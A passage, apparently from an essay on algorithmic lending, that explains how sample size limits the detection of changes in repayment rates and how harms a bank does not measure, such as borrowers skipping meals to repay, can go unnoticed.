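The limits that trigger a rewrite of the objective have to be wider than the random error in the figures. Suppose the bank lends to 50 people it would normally refuse, and 15 of them repay. The estimated repayment rate for refused applicants is then 30 per cent, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a change of 5 points could easily be due to chance. With 500 such loans the standard error falls to about 2 points, but at the same repayment rate 350 borrowers would default. Those defaults would cost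 the bank money and hurt the borrowers, which is a reason to use small loans for the test.

A harm that is missing from both tables could continue for years. Some borrowers might repay on time by skipping meals or by taking a second loan from a more expensive lender. Their credit scores would rise, the bank would earn its interest, and no result would prompt a rewrite. The bank could add a row for this harm once it knew about it, but every method can reveal only the side effects that it measures or that somebody thinks to raise. Verma and colleagues could protect highly educated women because the data included education and a user could name it in the request. To find out about the skipped meals, the bank would probably have to ask borrowers what they gave up to repay.
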